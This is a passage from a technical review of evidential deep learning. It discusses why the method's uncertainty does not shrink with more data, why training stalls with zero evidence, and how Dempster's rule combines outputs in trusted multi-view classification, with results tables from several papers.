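| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A photograph equally likely to be labelled "cat" or "dog" has the same S and u in every row. The last column shows that λ also distorts the predicted probabilities and therefore any estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the data.

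Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, derived the same formula differently, by treating evidential training as an approximation to Bayesian inference. They also showed that, on a finite dataset, a network flexible enough to fit every training label exactly gives every training example the same total evidence, 1/λ.

These papers simplify the 2018 method. They apply its penalty to the whole Dirichlet distribution, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempted the correct class. They also use the cross-entropy loss to derive the exact formula. Shen and colleagues prove that the squared error with the full penalty also has a fixed target, though that target has no simple formula.

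Even with the exemption, the strength does not depend on the amount of data. For the coin-flip input in the previous section, the best evidence value depended only on λ. For an input that always has the same label, there is no best value, so the final value depends on when training stops.

Real networks don't reach the ideal solution, so Shen and colleagues also tested four methods from this family on CIFAR-10. They trained each method on different numbers of images and measured its average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set. Accuracy rose with more training images, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero.

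Ordinary Bayesian inference avoids this problem because it uses one prior for the whole dataset, and that prior's influence fades as observations accumulate. Evidential training applies the penalty to every example, so the total penalty grows as fast as the data. A coin-toss simulation by Bengs and colleagues illustrates the difference, though apparently by accident. They measured spread as entropy, from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for the flat distribution. With 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy depended heavily on λ. It was 0 for λ = 0.00001, 4.87 for λ = 0.1 and 8.19 for λ = 10.

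However, with λ = 1, the entropy also fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. It depends almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, it is 8.19 both for 100 tosses with λ = 1 and for 1,000 tosses with λ = 10. A single penalty on the whole dataset would produce this pattern. With one penalty per toss, as in evidential training, the formula above predicts that the entropy would not fall this way as tosses accumulate.

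Shen and colleagues also found an error in two proofs in the 2022 paper, which take the entropy of a single point to be 0 when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the theorem that a small λ causes false certainty no longer holds. The theorem about permanent uncertainty becomes stronger, because any λ above zero, not just a large one, leaves permanent uncertainty.

### A comparison with retrained networks

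A fixed strength might still be harmless if it happened to be about right. To check this, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed a reference distribution in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* It comes from repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size from the same source, training an ordinary classifier on it, and recording the probability it predicts for a given input. The spread of these probabilities shows how much the prediction depends on the particular examples in the training set.

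Jürgens and colleagues used artificial data because only a simulation can supply unlimited fresh training sets. The data had two classes and one feature, x, and the true probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). Training inputs came only from values of x between 0 and 0.5, so the range from 0.5 to 1 had no training data. They built the reference from 100 training sets and compared it with evidential networks of the same design, trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

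Without a penalty, the evidential network's 95% band was so narrow that the distribution was close to a single point. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the band, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Jürgens and colleagues then tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance from the reference stayed relatively high for all of them, both in regions with training data and in regions without it. This result matters more than their theorem on penalised losses, which proves only that some value of λ gives a wrong answer for some input.

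They describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget because λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and the network can only distribute that total among them. In the reference distribution, by contrast, the total shrinks as the training set grows.

In a further experiment, 40 networks were trained on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs. With losses that score only the mean of the distribution, like the first of the three that Sensoy and colleagues considered, the strength varied widely from run to run. Parameters of (3, 1) and (300, 100), for example, have the same mean and so the same loss.

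The reference distribution is an imperfect standard because it depends on the network design, the loss and the optimiser. Jürgens and colleagues don't present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. Far from the data, it partly reflects how that kind of network extrapolates. But where training data is plentiful, it narrows as more arrives, a property that evidence values lack.

### Why the benchmark scores can still be good

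Evidential networks have often done well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This is possible even if the strength is arbitrary because, as Jürgens and colleagues point out, the task only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. Uncertainties of 0.02 for a familiar cat and 0.03 for an unfamiliar lorry work as well as 0.1 and 0.9, since the lorry ranks higher in both cases.

Shen and colleagues identify where the ranking comes from. Energy-based detectors, an established method, compute the energy −log Σ_k exp(z_k) from an ordinary classifier's raw scores z_k. Unfamiliar inputs should have higher energy than familiar ones. An evidential network with the exponential activation has total evidence Σ_k exp(z_k), so its uncertainty mass is u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(z_k)). This u increases with the energy, so the two rank any set of inputs identically. On this reading, an evidential network detects unfamiliar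 inputs by using the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, and the Dirichlet distribution is mainly a convenient way to train the network.

Their ablations support this. They replaced the evidential objective with the squared difference between log α_k and the log of a fixed target, which was 1 + 1/λ for the correct class and 1 for the others. The network detected unfamiliar images about as well as before. They also varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and smaller values always improved detection. A smaller λ sets a larger target for familiar inputs, which can separate them further from unfamiliar ones. A developer who chooses the λ that gives the best detection score will therefore push the reported uncertainty on familiar inputs towards zero, however small the training set is.

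Techniques meant to make detection more robust also had weaknesses. Prior Networks, which train on a set of unfamiliar images, did better when Shen and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a standard component of large image networks. Posterior Networks estimate density, meaning how common an input's features are in the training data. In a version with two features, the network mapped unfamiliar images to the same region as familiar ones, so even a good density estimate couldn't separate them.

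Results for the 2018 method vary greatly between studies. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, Shen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.962 with λ = 0.0001. Carlotti and colleagues measured 0.752 on the same pair of datasets, with an accuracy of 75% that varied by 15 points between runs. The studies used different networks and training settings, so λ may not explain the whole gap.

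### Repairs that improve the scores

Several researchers have modified the method, and some of the changes improve benchmark results without answering the theoretical objection. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) compares three of the modified versions with the 2018 method. The detection scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking on which higher is better. The unfamiliar images are house numbers. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

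| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 detection | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | 83.6 | 79.1 | 45.9 | 56.2 |
| Relaxed prior weight | 90.1 | 85.0 | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| Density-aware | 91.1 | 85.5 | 66.0 | 72.1 |
| Flexible | 91.2 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 75.4 |

Chen and colleagues' relaxed version tunes the prior weight W and drops the variance term. The gains are large, especially in accuracy. But W is another constant that doesn't depend on the size of the training set. In the derivation above, it would change S = K + 1/λ to S = W + 1/λ. Dropping the variance term also leaves a data loss that depends only on the mean, which can't determine the strength.

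The density-aware version is an earlier method by Yoon and Kim. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) addresses the problem that evidence values have no fixed range. An input very typical of the training data might get values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 for three classes. The first class has 83% of the evidence, but after adding the prior of 1 per class, its probability is only 0.35 and u is 0.96. The method therefore also bases its predictions on the density of the input's features, which is how common they are in the training data. This helps rank inputs by uncertainty. But when Yoon and Kim trained it on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, its uncertainty did not fall consistently as the number of images grew.

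Their newer method replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a weighted mixture of K Dirichlet distributions, each with extra evidence for one class. The network learns to set the weights and the amount of extra evidence for each input. For an ambiguous digit, the mixture can have one peak near "7" and another near "9", while a single Dirichlet distribution with every α_k ≥ 1 can't have two peaks. In the same experiment, the method's uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew.

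The theory requires this behaviour, but nothing guarantees it. The loss still compares a distribution with single labels, so the argument about the two forecasters applies unchanged. Larger training sets may also mean more weight updates, which could raise the evidence on their own. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the method still relies on external regularisation to control its epistemic uncertainty.

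### Repairs that answer the objection

To meet the objection, a method has to get its strength from somewhere other than a loss on labels. Carlotti and colleagues take it from the data directly. They train a classifier to estimate the class probabilities c_k(x) and, separately, a density model d(x) to estimate how common inputs like x are. With n training examples, the Dirichlet parameters are

α_k = prior + n × d(x) × c_k(x)

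Twice as much data now gives twice the evidence, and an input unlike anything in the training set gets almost none. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities as the amount of data grows, provided both estimates become accurate.

Their tests measure ranking and scale separately, using AUROC for ranking and a Brier score on unfamiliar images for scale. This Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and equal probabilities for all ten classes. It runs from 0 to 0.9, and a high score means the network is confident about images that belong to none of its classes. The table shows results for networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on Japanese characters.

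| Method | Accuracy on digits (%) | AUROC | Brier score on characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | 91.7 | 0.912 | 0.057 |
| Later relaxed version by Chen and colleagues | 99.4 | 0.991 | 0.705 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.4 | 0.983 | 0.609 |
| Density-aware | 99.4 | 0.999 | 0.010 |
| Carlotti and colleagues | 99.5 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The relaxed version ranks the characters almost perfectly but is still very confident about them. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing the factor n left accuracy at 95.0% and the AUROC for house numbers at 0.969, but raised the Brier score on familiar images from 0.098 to 0.765, a change that a benchmark measuring only ranking would not show.

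The density model is the method's weak point, since removing it reduced detection to chance. The method's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, which resemble those in CIFAR-10, was 0.900, compared with 0.907 for a deep ensemble. On spectra from a telescope survey, where galaxies and quasars were the familiar classes and stars were the unfamiliar one, its AUROC was 0.679, compared with 0.743 for the ensemble.

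The other answer is to supply the samples that Bengs and colleagues found missing. In distillation, an ensemble gives several sets of class probabilities for the same input, and a single evidential network is trained to reproduce their spread. Shen and colleagues note that the 2023 negative result doesn't apply here, because the loss compares the output with a distribution rather than a label.

The paper's own version, Bootstrap Distillation, trains 100 networks on random subsets of the training data and distils them into one. Its epistemic uncertainty fell towards zero as the dataset grew. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images was 0.949, against 0.929 for the 2018 method. On CIFAR-100, an older method that distils an ensemble scored 0.757 against 0.669. Prediction still takes one pass, but training requires 100 extra networks, and the final network inherits any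 fault in the ensemble.

### Evidence without a common unit

Even with these repairs, the scale of the evidence still depends on a chosen setting. A density is measured per unit of volume, so n × d(x) becomes a count only after someone chooses how large a neighbourhood of x to include. Measuring one feature in centimetres instead of metres would divide the density by 100. In Bootstrap Distillation, the scale depends on the size of the subsets, which each contain 80% of the training data. A simple average would vary only about half as much across these subsets as across fresh datasets of the full size, and a different percentage would give a different spread.

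The scale of the evidence matters when a formula combines values from different networks, but not when a single network ranks inputs by uncertainty, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking. For example, if two ten-class networks are trained on the same photographs, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01, their targets for total evidence on the same familiar image are 10 and 100. Adding their outputs as if they were counts would give the second network ten times the weight of the first, even though both learned from the same examples.

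## Training that stalls where the network assigns no evidence

Some evidential networks don't learn to tell the classes apart well enough for the scale of their evidence to matter. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) trained one on CIFAR-100 with ReLU and the squared-error loss from 2018. It classified 36% of the test images correctly, while an ordinary softmax network reached 76%. They traced the gap to training images for which the network outputs no evidence. The labels of those images stop affecting the network's weights.

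### One example with no evidence

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The gradient reaches the weights through the raw scores. For the logarithmic loss, log S − log α_y, the gradient for the score z_k is a product of two factors:

gradient for z_k = (1/S − y_k/α_k) × slope of the activation function at z_k

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces raw scores of −3 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and −2 for "lorry". ReLU turns all three into evidence values of 0, so S is 3. The first factor for "cat" is 1/3 − 1, or −0.67, so more evidence for "cat" would lower the loss. But ReLU is flat below zero, so the second factor, the slope, is 0, and so is the product. The product is also 0 for the other two classes, so the photograph changes no weights, even though it is labelled.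 The other two losses from 2018 and the penalty on evidence for wrong classes also contain the slope as a factor.

Pandey and Yu call the set of outputs without evidence the zero-evidence region. Softplus and the exponential function approach this region without reaching it, but their slopes shrink as the evidence shrinks. The table gives the gradient for "cat" with the scores above and with every score lowered by 10.

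| Output layer | Scores −3, −1, −2 | Scores −13, −11, −12 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus | −0.032 | −0.0000015 |
| Exponential | −0.033 | −0.0000015 |

Softmax avoids the problem because it has no prior. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that softmax is the same as an exponential evidential layer without the added 1. Without it, α_k equals e_k, and the slope of the exponential is also e_k. The gradient for the correct class is then (1/S − 1/e_y) × e_y = p_y − 1, which stays large however small the evidence is. With the added 1, the gradient becomes e_y/S − e_y/(1 + e_y), and both terms approach zero as the evidence does. The prior of 1 per class lets the network express complete ignorance but also makes it hard to train the network out of that state.

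Pandey and Yu favour the exponential activation because its slope is larger than softplus's when the scores are negative. For a score z, the ratio of the two slopes is 1 + exp(z), so it is below 2 for negative scores and approaches 1 as they become more negative. The difference is much greater when a network assigns strong evidence to a wrong class. With 100 classes and an evidence value of 900 for one wrong class, the gradient that should reduce that evidence is 0.001 with ReLU or softplus and 0.9 with the exponential.

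### How the evidence falls to zero

With ReLU, ordinary training can push an example into the zero-evidence region. If the cat photograph has a negative score for "cat" and a positive one for "dog", only the "dog" score has a gradient. Training lowers that score until it reaches zero, after which training on the photograph no longer changes any score.

Pandey and Yu demonstrated this by training LeNet on four handwritten digits, using ReLU and the squared-error loss, without dropout or a penalty. The network learned the 3 and the 6, but its evidence for the other two images fell to zero after a few iterations. Training accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations, whereas a softmax network quickly learned all four. In a larger dataset, updates from other images can change the shared weights and make an image's evidence positive again. But if every image of one class has a negative score for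 that class, little else in training can raise the score, and the network may never predict the class.

The penalty also pushes evidence toward zero. It exempts evidence for the correct class, but early in training the network can't yet distinguish the classes. Suppose it assigns every class the same evidence value e for every image. The logarithmic loss is then log K for any e, while the penalty falls as e shrinks. Until the network starts to distinguish the classes, the easiest way to reduce the total loss is to reduce the evidence for all of them.

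This pressure grows with the number of classes. With e = 1 for every class, the penalty is 1.1 for ten classes and 11.6 for 100. The squared-error loss never exceeds 2, so a penalty with weight 1 can easily outweigh it when there are many classes.

At least when the classes are separable, the training problem has a better solution than collapse. Assigning ample evidence to the correct class and none to the others would bring both the loss and the penalty close to zero. A collapsed network fails to reach this solution because the gradients leading to it are too small.

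### The correct-evidence regulariser

Pandey and Yu's remedy is an extra loss term that rewards evidence for the correct class:

extra term = −u × log e_y

Training treats the uncertainty mass u as a constant weight when computing the gradient. With the exponential activation, log e_y equals the raw score z_y, so the term −u log e_y contributes a gradient of −u to that score. This contribution is −1 when there is no evidence and shrinks toward zero as evidence accumulates.

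*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) extends the term to other activations by writing it as −u × z_y, and switches it off once z_y is positive. The paper also proposes an activation called SELU (shifted exponential linear unit), which equals exp(z) for scores up to zero and z + 1 above zero. SELU keeps the exponential's slope at low evidence but grows only linearly for large scores.

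The regulariser also changes the uncertainty that a successfully trained network outputs. In the earlier coin-flip example with λ = 1 and the exponential activation, adding the 2023 term lowers the uncertainty mass from 0.89 to about 0.36. The 2025 version stops acting when the evidence value reaches 1, which gives an uncertainty mass of 0.5. The regulariser therefore restores learning but adds another arbitrary influence on the strength, since the data is the same in all three cases.

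### Accuracy with and without the repair

Pandey and Yu tested the three activations with different penalty weights, each phased in over ten epochs. The first table shows test accuracy (%) with the squared-error loss. The last column shows results for the exponential network with the correct-evidence regulariser added.

| Dataset | Penalty weight | Softmax | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | With regulariser |
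|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2 | 19.9 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95.4 | 49.7 | 93.5 | 19.0 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0 | 75.7 | 35.8 | 20.5 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 75.7 | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
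| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 75.7 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 66.6 |

The penalty weight of 1 from the 2018 paper works for handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-100 it leaves all three standard versions no more accurate than guessing. Even without a penalty, the ReLU and softplus versions are far less accurate than softmax on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 without a penalty, all three versions match softmax or come close, so training doesn't always stall.

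The other two losses from 2018 have no upper limit and are less affected by the penalty. These results are for CIFAR-100, where softmax again scored 75.7%.

| Loss | Penalty weight | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1 | 20.3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 68.6 |
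| Averaged cross-entropy | 0 | 66.4 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| Averaged cross-entropy | 0.1 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Averaged cross-entropy | 1 | 1.0 | 73.1 | 37.4 | 69.4 |

These figures don't support a general preference for the exponential. It does best without a penalty, but softplus does better with a penalty weight of 1, and with the averaged cross-entropy softplus also beats the regularised network. A likely reason the exponential does worse with the penalty is that its steep slope also amplifies the penalty's gradient when there is a lot of evidence for wrong classes.

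Pandey and Yu linked the low accuracy to missing evidence by counting the CIFAR-100 training images with average evidence of at most 0.01 per class, which means an uncertainty mass of at least 0.99. With the logarithmic loss and a penalty weight of 1, the count was all 50,000 images for ReLU, 48,318 for the exponential and 29,483 for softplus. With the regulariser, it was 30.

The regulariser also helps when there are few labelled examples. Pandey and colleagues adapted a pretrained image network to all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, using five examples of each and a penalty weight of 1. The ReLU network reached exactly 1% accuracy. The exponential network reached 49.1% without the regulariser and 77.0% with it. The regulariser also raised the exponential network's AUROC for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.633 to 0.882. The gains were small with milder settings and full datasets. On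 the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, for example, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.6%.

The two papers report very different results for ReLU. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same type of network, it scored 85.3% in the 2023 paper and 33.1% in the 2025 paper. The number of classes doesn't determine the outcome either. The 2025 paper also tested a face-restoration system that chooses among 1,024 image codes, using the logarithmic loss with a penalty weight of 1. The ReLU version failed, with a mean squared pixel error of 15,437 against 447 for the original system, but the exponential version reached 491 without the regulariser and 456 with it.

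### Weakening or delaying the penalty

Dropping the penalty, as Chen and colleagues recommend, removes one cause of collapse but can make the uncertainty mass less useful. Pandey and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 images with the fast gradient sign method. Without a penalty, the uncertainty mass stayed low as the attacks grew stronger and accuracy fell. A larger penalty raised the uncertainty but reduced accuracy.

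Another option is to raise the weight more slowly. The 2018 schedule reaches 0.1 in the first epoch, but a final weight of only 0.01 reduced the exponential network to chance accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the squared-error loss.

Hayta and colleagues phased the penalty in much more slowly on recordings of 30 spoken commands. With softplus and the averaged cross-entropy, the penalty's weight reached only 0.5 after 200 epochs. Accuracy was 96.9%, against 97.2% for softmax and 96.7% for the same evidential network without a penalty. They then rejected each network's most uncertain predictions until 99.9% of the remaining ones were correct. When uncertainty mass determined which predictions to reject, the evidential network trained with the penalty still classified 81.6% of all recordings correctly, compared with 47.1% without it. The softmax network, with entropy as the uncertainty measure, classified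 88.4% correctly.

This supports increasing the penalty gradually, although neither Hayta and colleagues nor Pandey and Yu compared fast and slow schedules with the same final weight. Starting from a pretrained network might also help. Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet network learned with the same settings that gave 1% accuracy with the exponential on CIFAR-100, perhaps because its pretrained weights already separated the classes. It still did consistently worse than an ordinary network when both could reject uncertain predictions.

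### What a stalled network looks like

The clearest sign of stalled training is low accuracy on the training data. An overfitted network, by contrast, does badly only on new data. If the network assigns no evidence to any class, the logarithmic loss stays at log K, where K is the number of classes (0.69 for two classes, 4.61 for 100). The uncertainty mass is close to 1 even for training images, and every class has a probability of about 1/K.

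With ReLU, the evidence values can be exactly equal, and software that breaks ties by choosing the first class then makes the network predict that class for every input. This would explain why ReLU scored exactly 1.00% on CIFAR-100 in all three runs at a penalty weight of 1, since the test set has 100 images of each of its 100 classes. On unbalanced data the same fault can look less serious, because always predicting the most common class can still score well. One of the evidential baselines in Alege's study shows signs of this problem.

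Softplus and the exponential leave tiny differences between classes, so a network can give the classes nearly equal probabilities and still rank them better than chance. Pandey and colleagues report such a case on CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight of 1. Accuracy fell to 34.3%, but the ECE was only 1.6% because confidence was also low. With the regulariser, accuracy was about 70%, but the network was strongly underconfident and its ECE was 26.4%, so the collapsed network would look far better on ECE alone.

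### Intended caution or a training fault

Pandey and colleagues describe the 2018 method's high uncertainty in low-evidence regions as intentional. The prior and the penalty keep uncertainty high near class boundaries and far from the training data, which guards against confident mistakes. On this view, the problem is activations that also stop the network from learning, although the researchers still call the vanishing gradients a fundamental limitation in their conclusion.

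Assigning no evidence is reasonable when a network trained only on cats and dogs is shown a photograph of a lorry. It is harder to defend for a labelled training image, because the label supplies the information the network lacks. Sensoy and colleagues phased in the penalty so that the network could still learn from such images later, which a permanent stall prevents.

The network stays cautious about unfamiliar inputs after the repair, so that caution doesn't depend on the stall. In Pandey and Yu's CIFAR-100 experiment, adding the regulariser lowered the average uncertainty mass for images of house numbers only from 0.77 to 0.76, and the AUROC stayed at 0.88.

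The gradient is weak at low evidence because the method requires non-negative evidence and adds a prior of 1 per class. Leaky ReLU, a standard remedy for inactive ReLU units, has a slight slope below zero and would therefore produce negative evidence. As a result, even a correct implementation of the published loss, activation and penalty can give the same prediction for every input when trained on 100 classes.

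Whether the weak gradient stalls training depends on the activation, the loss, the penalty schedule and probably the learning rate, all of which a developer can change. Developers can detect the problem from training accuracy before they test uncertainty. If a study skips that check and uses a stalled network as its evidential baseline, the result is a poor guide to how well a trained evidential network would perform. Adding more sources doesn't help a stalled network, because evidence values of zero add up to zero.

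## Trusted multi-view classification: rules for combining several Dirichlet outputs

Once every source has a working network, a formula must combine the separate Dirichlet distributions into one. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes its formula from Dempster–Shafer theory, and its experiments are the main evidence that evidential networks can combine sources well. Other formulas can produce very different probabilities from the same outputs.

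### One network per source

Han and colleagues give each source its own evidential network, which outputs beliefs b_k and an uncertainty mass u. They then merge the outputs by late combination, using a version of Dempster's rule that they call reduced because it handles fewer numbers. The original rule allows belief in any set of the K classes, which can require up to 2^K numbers per source. An evidential network assigns belief only to single classes and leaves the rest uncommitted, so K + 1 numbers are enough.

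The rule multiplies each number from source 1 by each number from source 2. A product counts towards class k if both numbers support k, or if one supports k and the other is uncommitted. The product of the two uncertainty masses remains uncommitted. Products that pair different classes are contradictory, and the rule discards them. With C as the total of the discarded products,

C = Σ_{i≠j} b1_i × b2_j

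b_k = (b1_k b2_k + b1_k u2 + b2_k u1) / (1 − C)

u = u1 u2 / (1 − C)

Dividing by 1 − C makes the remaining numbers add up to one again. For more than two sources, the rule combines the first two, then combines the result with each remaining source in turn. The order of the sources doesn't change the final result.

Suppose the earlier photograph, which gave evidence values of 8 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry", has a caption that gives 3, 0 and 0 for the same classes.

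| | Cat | Dog | Lorry | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief from photograph | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Belief from caption | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Combined | 0.826 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.130 |

The contradictory part C is 0.083 × 0.5, or 0.042. To get back to a Dirichlet distribution, Han and colleagues set S = K/u and e_k = b_k × S, which gives evidence values of 19, 1 and 0. The same result follows from a shorter formula. Since b_k/u equals e_k/K, the factor 1 − C cancels and

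e_k = e1_k + e2_k + e1_k × e2_k / K

For "cat" this is 8 + 3 + 24/3 = 19. So the reduced rule adds the evidence values, plus a bonus for every class that both sources support.

The training loss is the averaged cross-entropy plus the 2018 penalty, whose weight rises slowly from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues compute this loss for each source and for the combined output, then add the losses. Each source is therefore trained on the label of the whole example.

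Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove some properties of the rule in an extended version, *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*. A source with u = 1 leaves the other opinion unchanged. Adding a source never increases the uncertainty mass, even if that source contradicts the others, because C is at most (1 − u1)(1 − u2), so 1 − C is at least u2 and the combined u is at most u1.

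The extended version also adds an artificial source. Han and colleagues join the features of all sources, train another evidential network on them, and combine its output with the other networks' outputs using the same rule. The method therefore also combines sources at the feature level, although the extra network uses the same information as the others.

### Accuracy on real data

The six main datasets are small by current standards, and in five of them the sources are different numerical descriptions of the same image or video. Handwritten has 2,000 digits with six descriptions each. PIE has 680 photographs of 68 faces, Scene15 has 4,485 photographs of places, and Caltech101 has 8,677 photographs in 101 classes. HMDB has 6,718 video clips of 51 human actions. The sixth dataset, CUB, pairs images with text and is limited here to ten kinds of bird.

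The baselines were Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, an attention network that learns its own uncertainty, and the 2018 evidential network. The table gives accuracies (%) averaged over 30 runs. Each baseline uses only the source on which it did best.

| Dataset | Best baseline | 2018 evidential network | Reduced Dempster's rule | With the joined source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
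| CUB | 90.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| PIE | 84.4 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| Caltech101 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Scene15 | 53.0 | 46.4 | 67.7 | 71.6 |
| HMDB | 59.9 | 59.9 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

The gains are large on PIE, Scene15 and HMDB and below one point on the other three. When Han and colleagues removed one source at a time, accuracy fell to 84.1–89.6% on PIE and 55.7–64.4% on Scene15, so every source contributed. However, a method with several sources has more information than a baseline with one, and this table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from that extra information and how much from the combination rule.

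Han and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which the baseline also received both sources, on Food101 and NYUD. Food101 pairs 86,796 photographs of food with text from web pages, and NYUD has a colour image and a depth image of each of 4,587 objects. The baseline joins the features of both sources and passes them to one evidential classifier.

| Method | Food101 accuracy (%) | NYUD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
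| Evidential network, best source | 87.4 | 57.8 |
| Evidential network, joined features | 90.5 | 64.5 |
| Reduced Dempster's rule | 91.3 | 66.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a second source, which adds 3.1 points on Food101 and 6.7 on NYUD. Using separate networks and the combination rule adds another 0.8 and 1.7 points. This smaller gain may not come from the rule, because the method also trains each source's network separately to predict the label, using an extra loss that the joined network doesn't have.

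A later comparison by other researchers is less favourable to the extended method. *Trusted Multi-view Learning with Label Noise* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it as a baseline, alongside a newer evidential network that received the joined features of all sources. On clean data, this network did better than the extended method on three of five datasets.

| Dataset | Joined evidential network (%) | Extended Dempster method (%) |
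|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| PIE | 90.9 | 87.1 |
| BBC news articles | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| Caltech101, 20 classes | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| Leaves, 100 species | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Most of these gaps are small. The largest, on PIE, is about five photographs in a test set of 136. Xu and colleagues ran each method five times. The newer network also weights evidence values by how informative they are, so it differs from the 2018 method in more than its inputs. Still, the results on clean data give no general reason to prefer Dempster's rule to joining the features.

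On SUN RGB-D, a harder set of 10,335 colour and depth images of indoor scenes, the rule reached 60.7% accuracy, or 61.3% with the joined source, against 59.5% for the best earlier method. When Han and colleagues set aside every image for which u exceeded the belief in every class, the error rate fell from 38.7% to 18.7%. The rule took the same amount of computation as averaging the outputs of two networks.

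### Noisy sources

The strongest evidence for the method comes from experiments that add noise to some sources at test time. In the 2021 paper, Han and colleagues added random noise to half of the sources. In the extended version, they added it to one source, or to three of the six for the Handwritten dataset. This time the baselines received the joined features of all sources. Accuracies were similar without noise, but as the noise grew, the baselines lost a lot of accuracy while the reduced rule's accuracy remained much more stable.

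The rule explains the stability if noise lowers the evidence. If noise reduces the caption's evidence values to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined values are about 8.7, 1.1 and 0.1, almost the same as for the photograph alone. A network with joined features has no separate number for the caption's reliability, so noise in the caption can disturb the whole prediction.

If noise instead made the caption's network output 30 for "dog", the combined values would be 8 for "cat" and 41 for "dog", and the rule would offer no protection. The loss doesn't prevent this, because training uses no noisy inputs. It seems to have happened seldom in the experiments by Han and colleagues, where the uncertainty mass was usually much higher for noisy test data than for clean data and rose further with stronger noise. But this kind of noise is easy to recognise, and a blurred photograph or a misleading document may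 resemble the training data much more closely.

### Four rules for two sources that agree

Dempster's rule is one of several rules used to combine Dirichlet outputs. In *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also list averaging and weighting. *An Uncertainty-Aware Dynamic Decision Framework for Progressive Multi-Omics Integration in Classification Tasks* (2025) applies Dempster's rule to several kinds of molecular data, and *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) uses a form of averaging.

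To compare the rules, suppose there are two classes and two sources, each with evidence of 2 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. Each source alone gives class 1 a probability of 3/4.

| Rule | Combined evidence | u | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the evidence values | 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| Evidence addition | 4, 0 | 0.33 | 0.833 |
| Reduced Dempster's rule | 6, 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
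| Multiplying the class probabilities | none | none | 0.900 |

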